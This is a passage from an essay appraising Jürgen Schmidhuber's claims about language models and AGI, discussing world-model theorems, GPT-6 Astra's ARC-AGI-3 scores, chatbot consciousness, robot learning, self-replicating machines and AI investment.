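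*Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* explains that DeepSeek-R1's rewards depended on reaching a correct answer, so it could learn to outline a plan or check its conclusion without being shown how. An outline is a list of subgoals written in words.

Schmidhuber sees DeepSeek's R1 as a descendant of the design he set out in *On Learning to Think* (2015). The controller in that design can query its world model without simulating the future step by step, and it can ignore the model where it is unreliable. On 31 January 2025 he wrote on X that DeepSeek uses elements of this "reinforcement learning prompt engineer" and of a 2018 refinement that combines the controller and the world model "into a single net". The page *Deepseek* reproduces the post with his references.

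The comparison is loose, because DeepSeek trained a single network throughout and never had a separate controller. But the post matters for his larger argument because it means he thinks an intelligent agent needs both prediction and control, but can do both with one network. His statement that a foundation model "alone is not an AI" is then reasonable for a pre-trained predictor, but he can't easily apply it to R1 while also claiming R1 as an example of his design.

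R1 lacked curiosity. People chose its problems and already knew the answers, and it received no reward for discovering something that improved its model of the world. His comparison with the baby still holds on this point.

### A theorem about agents and world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) used mathematics to examine whether an agent could become good at many tasks without learning a model of its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that it could, because the world is its own best model.

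Their proof covers environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent can see everything and get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n subgoals. It doesn't have to be perfect, but its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can work out P with an error of at most

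√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with 11 subgoals, 0.075 for 101 and 0.024 for 1,001. An agent that can handle longer tasks must therefore contain a more accurate model.

The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose a stiff door opens on some fraction of pushes. An observer gives the agent 100 pushes and asks it to make the door open either at most 60 times or more than 60 times, whichever it chooses. A competent agent will choose the more likely outcome. The observer then changes the threshold of 60 until the agent switches, which shows roughly how often the door opens. The agent's choices contain this information even if nobody designed the agent to have a world model.

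A second theorem shows that this isn't true of agents that optimize only for the next step, which can behave perfectly without revealing anything about these probabilities. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The method recovered the environment's rules with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions.

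The result supports one of Schmidhuber's central points, that an agent can't be generally competent at long tasks without knowing how actions change the world. But it also weakens the case for building a separate world model. The theorem applies to any sufficiently capable agent, whatever its design or training, so a language model that became good enough at a wide range of long tasks would already have to contain a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" in many senses, and that even a policy for choosing actions can implicitly contain one.

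The theorem shows that the information is present, but not whether the agent uses it to plan. It also covers only the environment in which the agent is competent, so an agent that is excellent at programming may know nothing about kitchens. The original proof doesn't cover agents that see only part of their surroundings, as all real agents do, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to them. The paper also shows that the result requires an agent to handle only combinations of two alternatives.

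### GPT-6 Astra in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on most of what Schmidhuber asks for, though only on a screen. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Earlier in 2026, language models did very badly at this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

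OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software around the model that controls, among other things, what information the model keeps between requests. In the standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed conversations that grew too long. The two scores also used different amounts of reasoning. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the other.

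OpenAI's announcement gives only the higher figure, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the company for relying on it. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. But the higher score is the relevant one for judging whether a system built on a language model can explore and plan, because a system with a working memory still counts as an agent. The gap between the scores mainly shows how much they depend on memory outside the weights.

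Astra also learned quickly. With the better memory and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Its notes recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. In a third set-up, where it could run code, it wrote programs to simulate each game and search for solutions. For a maze with moving guards, it also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. This behaviour is very close to Schmidhuber's description of an agent that experiments, builds a world model and plans with it, although Astra's model consisted of notes and code rather than a second neural network.

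The result makes it hard to argue that systems based on language models can't do these things, but it doesn't show that they can do them in every environment. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Because the games have no randomness, an agent can do well without knowing which surprises to ignore, such as random noise on a television screen. Astra also explored in order to win, whereas a curious baby will drop a spoon again and again without any reward.

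### Why chatbots sound conscious

Schmidhuber uses the same distinction to explain why people take chatbots for conscious beings. He told Kantrowitz that language models have read "everything about consciousness", including countless novels, so they can talk about it convincingly. But he considers them too simple to have a reason of their own to develop consciousness.

Schmidhuber thinks a planning agent has a reason to represent itself. Its world model forms internal representations of whatever keeps appearing in its experience, such as faces or glasses. Because the agent is involved in everything it does, the model also comes to represent the agent, and planning activates that representation. In front of a mirror, the agent would soon notice that it can control its reflection but not the person across the room. Schmidhuber calls this self-awareness, and in remarks collected by organism.earth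 he says we "already have" conscious, self-aware machines.

His point about chatbots is convincing. A model trained on human descriptions of feelings would produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything, so those descriptions are poor evidence that it has feelings. His argument about planning agents is weaker. It explains why an agent might represent itself, but many people use "conscious" to mean that there is something it feels like to be that agent, and a self-model doesn't establish this. Schmidhuber admits that no definition of consciousness is universally accepted.

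He also judges robots and chatbots by different standards. When Kantrowitz asked whether robots really feel pain, he answered that we can judge only by behaviour, so a robot cat that hides from a man who hits it is afraid. By that standard, a chatbot's convincing talk about fear should also be some evidence of fear. To exclude it, he has to look at how the system works inside, and then language-model agents that plan are a difficult case for him. One of Astra's notes recorded the turn and its character's position, and that the character was facing west and carrying nothing. That is a very thin self-model, but it is the kind that, in his theory, a planning agent will develop.

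## Whether language models bring artificial general intelligence nearer

Schmidhuber's answers from 2024 to 2026 sound different partly because he was answering different questions. In July 2024 he told 田 that scaling present LLMs "has little to do with AGI", by which he meant AGI "that learns like humans learn". His "clear no" of July 2026 applied to a language model working by itself, and he immediately added that one could serve as a component. His September 2026 note on self-improvement is about a further step, in which machines improve their own hardware as well as their software.

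In a 2024 interview, Schmidhuber already required AGI to have physical ability. He contrasted "true AGI in the physical world" with the AI behind the screen, and said AI had a long way to go before it could replace plumbers or electricians. So his view has mostly become more exact, but he has also conceded some of his earlier position. If a language model can be an agent's world model, a better language model gives the agent better predictions to plan with, which makes scaling relevant to AGI.

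### The plumber test

Schmidhuber argues that general intelligence includes what a plumber does, and that no present machine can do a plumber's work. Shwartz-Ziv and Roush summarise his view of today's systems as "superhuman behind the screen but helpless at a leaky pipe". In his view, text and other web data don't supply the missing skill, so a network that learns only from them won't become an AGI.

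He uses the same example against the Turing test. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed calling a machine intelligent if a person exchanging typed messages with it can't tell it from a human. According to StationLM, Schmidhuber told Kantrowitz that many AIs now pass it, and that this only shows how bad the test is, because no AI can do what a little boy or a plumber does with his hands.

This test assumes that general intelligence requires physical ability, which is the point in dispute. A paralysed engineer can't mend a pipe either, but nobody doubts that engineer's general intelligence. The engineer could still talk somebody else through the repair, so a fairer test might be whether an AI could guide an unskilled person, or a robot with good enough hands, through a job in a house the AI has never seen. That would separate knowing what to do from having the body to do it, which Schmidhuber's version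 tests together.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI uses the term "AGI" much more loosely. In the spring he said that text models were "going to go to AGI" (Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Within days Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration of the year, and TechSpot noted his commercial interest in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

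*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither of them offered a definition or a test. It also lists tests that researchers have proposed, several of which involve a body or ordinary jobs. In Wozniak's coffee test, a robot must walk into a strange house and make coffee. Nilsson's employment test is whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do, which include plumbing. Schmidhuber's definition is therefore fairly conventional. It is even close to the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because a great deal of that work is physical.

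Astra's work, by contrast, all happens on a computer. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) lists laying out a circuit board, drafting a tax return and booking a tennis court. Even there its results are uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs. Brockman and Huang have a reasonable case if "general" means a wide range of difficult intellectual work, but not if it means everything a person can do, even just at a desk.

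### Proofs and pipes

Recent results in mathematics are harder for Schmidhuber to explain away. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have well-behaved solutions. According to AGI Society, an unreleased model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to put it into formal language and verify it. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November.

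He could answer that mathematics resembles chess, which is hard for people but manageable for computers. In Deutsche Telekom's 2017 *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he says that recognising faces, glasses and chairs is "hugely more difficult" than playing chess. Computers had beaten the best chess players since 1997, but a neural network from his group did not beat people at recognising traffic signs until 2011. On this view, producing a proof is little evidence that a machine can find its way around a kitchen.

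But this answer doesn't fit well with his old ambition to build an artificial scientist. In the Deutsche Telekom interview he calls AI "the ultimate science", because anyone who builds a proper AI has also solved all the other problems. By that standard, being able to prove the Riemann hypothesis matters much more than being able to fix a dripping tap.

His 2024 sentence still holds if read literally. The systems that prove theorems don't learn as a baby learns, and developers have added a lot of reinforcement learning to the LLMs he was describing. But the sentence also gave the impression that language models were peripheral to progress toward general intelligence, and that impression no longer holds. A machine that can settle questions that defeated mathematicians for generations has at least one large part of general intelligence, even if it lacks others.

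### Robots with language models inside

The claim that no machine can do a plumber's work seems to hold for now. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves*, reports that industry executives at a December 2025 conference said robots were close to figuring out door handles. The executives dismissed parkour and backflips as misleading signs of progress and thought the real advance was in robots' ability to think for themselves.

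In 2017 Schmidhuber told Deutsche Telekom that AI had not yet reached the level of a crow or a monkey. He expected that to take "another few years", perhaps not exactly five, but not many decades. Nine years later, software does many things that no monkey could, but no robot climbs, forages and handles unfamiliar objects as well as a monkey does. His forecast was too vague to be proved wrong outright, but "another few years" was clearly too optimistic. At about the same time, he predicted that he would soon be able to teach a little robot to assemble a smartphone by showing it how and talking to it. When Kantrowitz read this prediction back to him in July 2026 and asked how far away it was, Schmidhuber said it was getting closer and blamed the hardware.

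Engineers can test whether web data can teach physical skills, because many robots now run on models built from language models. Engineers usually take a network pre-trained on text and images, then train it on recordings of robots at work, often with a person steering by remote control, until it produces movements as well as words. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, represented each movement as a few tokens, so the same network could write a sentence or move a robot's arm. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which was not built from a language model.

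The RT-2 team found that web data helped the robot recognise objects that had never appeared in its robot recordings, but taught it no new movements. It could reach for those objects only in ways that the recordings contained. One would expect roughly the same limit from reading about wet glasses without ever holding one. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li making a similar distinction between the structure of text and the structure of space and time, including how objects respond to force.

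A robot can learn the missing movements through practice. In November 2025 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6, which joins a language model of about 4 billion weights to a smaller network that produces the movements. The system learned first from human demonstrations and then from its own attempts, while another network estimated how far each attempt was from success. Practice more than doubled its output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at tasks such as making espresso and assembling boxes.

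That is good enough for some factories, but a plumber's job has more steps. If a repair has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete only about 12% of repairs without a mistake. A good robot can notice a mistake and try again, but that won't undo damage such as a flooded kitchen.

These systems support Schmidhuber's current view better than the one he seemed to hold in 2024. The language model is a component, as he conceded in July, and a useful one, but it still needs data from a body.

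### The finger that broke

Schmidhuber attributes the slow progress mainly to robot bodies, which improve slowly. Computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941, when Konrad Zuse's machine in Berlin managed about one operation per second. He says the same money now buys almost a billion billion operations per second. (Eighty-five years at that rate gives a factor of 10¹⁷, a tenth of a billion billion, so his figures roughly agree.) Computing improves 100,000-fold over 25 years, while he guesses that walking robots became perhaps three times better. At that pace, a tenfold improvement in robots would take about 52 years.

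His comparison between the price of computing and the quality of robots is rough, because nobody can measure whether one robot is three times better than another. A computer that is 100,000 times faster isn't 100,000 times more useful either. But the general point is hard to dispute, and he has learned it from experience. About twenty years ago his group worked with iCub, a robot built in northern Italy to look like a small child. It set its own goals and invented its own experiments, as his theory recommends. After three experiments, a tendon in one of its fingers broke and a technician had to fix it. He told Kantrowitz that a human hand has millions of sensors and starts to heal when it is cut.

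Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence disagrees about the cause. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, he says that robotics has "been always bottlenecked on intelligence". His evidence is that more than a decade ago, robots could clean an entire house if a person controlled them remotely, so the hardware was evidently good enough. Hausman's company sells the intelligence, which gives him a commercial interest in this view, but his evidence is good.

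They may both be right, because learning with a robotic hand damages it more than using it does. A person who steers a robot already knows not to force a stuck drawer. A robot that learns like a baby has to discover this by trial and error, and may break a finger each time it gets it wrong. Fragile hardware is therefore an especially serious problem for the kind of learning Schmidhuber favours. Training on human demonstrations avoids much of the damage, and so does practice inside a world model, which he has recommended since 1990.

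The hardware is not a limit of language models as such in either case. A broken tendon would hinder a controller with a perfect world model just as much. If Schmidhuber is right about the hardware, it explains why physical AGI is late, but this makes language models look less at fault and gives no reason to prefer his design to one based on a language model. If Hausman is right, the missing part is software, and it matters much more that text doesn't teach movement.

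### A robot that can build robots

Schmidhuber expects the turning point to come with a robot that is "just smart enough to learn to operate all the already existing machines". His reasoning starts from 3D printers, which can already print some of their own parts. No printer can make a complete copy of itself, he told 田, because that also takes machines to mine and refine the raw materials, machines to make those machines, and many people to run and repair everything. If robots could do those people's jobs, they could build more robots without them, and each generation could improve the design.

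If a colony of machines took a year to build a copy of itself, and each copy did the same, one colony would become 1,024 in ten years and about a million in twenty. Schmidhuber calls this self-replication the ultimate form of scaling. He expects "enormous commercial pressure" to create such machines because their owners would become very rich. He also expects the machines to spread beyond Earth, perhaps to Mercury first, because our biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy.

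To multiply without human help, robots would have to make every part of themselves. If they could make everything except the computer chips, their numbers could grow only as fast as human-run factories supplied the chips, and chip factories are among the most complicated workplaces in the world. A robot that could replace every person in that supply chain would need a very wide range of skills. Schmidhuber's "just smart enough" is therefore a higher standard than it sounds, and probably higher than being able to do a plumber's work.

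Even on Schmidhuber's own account, language models could matter most in improving hardware. He told Kantrowitz that the methods that already work well behind the screen will improve machinery in the physical world. Engineers design motors, sensors and factories on computers, and Astra can already lay out a circuit board. A language model that never controlled a robot could still bring AGI nearer by helping to design a robot hand that doesn't break. In his September note, Schmidhuber already treats self-improving software as practical, but he doesn't estimate how much it can speed up hardware development.

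### LeCun and the investors

Yann LeCun, one of the Turing Award winners whom Schmidhuber accuses of failing to credit earlier work, has reached much the same conclusion. In a lecture described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that today's systems fool us into thinking they are smart because they handle language well, but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He wants agents that plan with a world model, as Schmidhuber does. Schmidhuber argues that LeCun's best-known recent method, JEPA, belongs to a family of methods that Schmidhuber himself published in 1992.

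LeCun and Schmidhuber differ over what to do with language models. LeCun sees the approach as essentially a dead end and wants to train on video, audio and other sensor data. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports that he grants language models are useful but says they won't lead to real intelligence. Schmidhuber would keep them as a possible component, and the robot results support this view. In April, LeCun complained that almost no AI agents could predict the outcome of their actions. By September, Astra was writing programs to simulate unfamiliar games and checking its predictions, so that complaint now applies mainly to the physical world.

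LeCun is also more cautious than Schmidhuber about timing. He said that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. Schmidhuber gives no date but hopes to see it in his lifetime. Their agreement on world models is some evidence for the approach, since they agree on so little else, but LeCun has raised over $1 billion for a company that builds them, and Schmidhuber now advises such a company.

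LeCun called the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS". Schmidhuber objects to the spending mostly on arithmetic grounds. If companies put $1,000 billion into chips for data centres and computing keeps getting ten times cheaper every five years, the same computing power will cost $100 billion five years later, and somebody will have lost $900 billion. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he applies the same reasoning to a $500 billion data centre. The arithmetic is correct if the trend holds, but chips can earn back their cost before they become obsolete, and companies already plan to write off their servers over about five or six years. He says nobody has a business model that could recover the money. He points to the free cash flow of Google and Microsoft, which by his figures has fallen from around $100 billion to $10 or 20 billion, but any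 company that invests heavily has less cash at first, even if the investment later pays off. He also expects competition to keep prices down, because he thinks an open model matches each new record-breaking model within a few months. Ha, whose company is about to start training language models, told the Sakana AI symposium that foundation models are among the fastest-depreciating financial assets in history.
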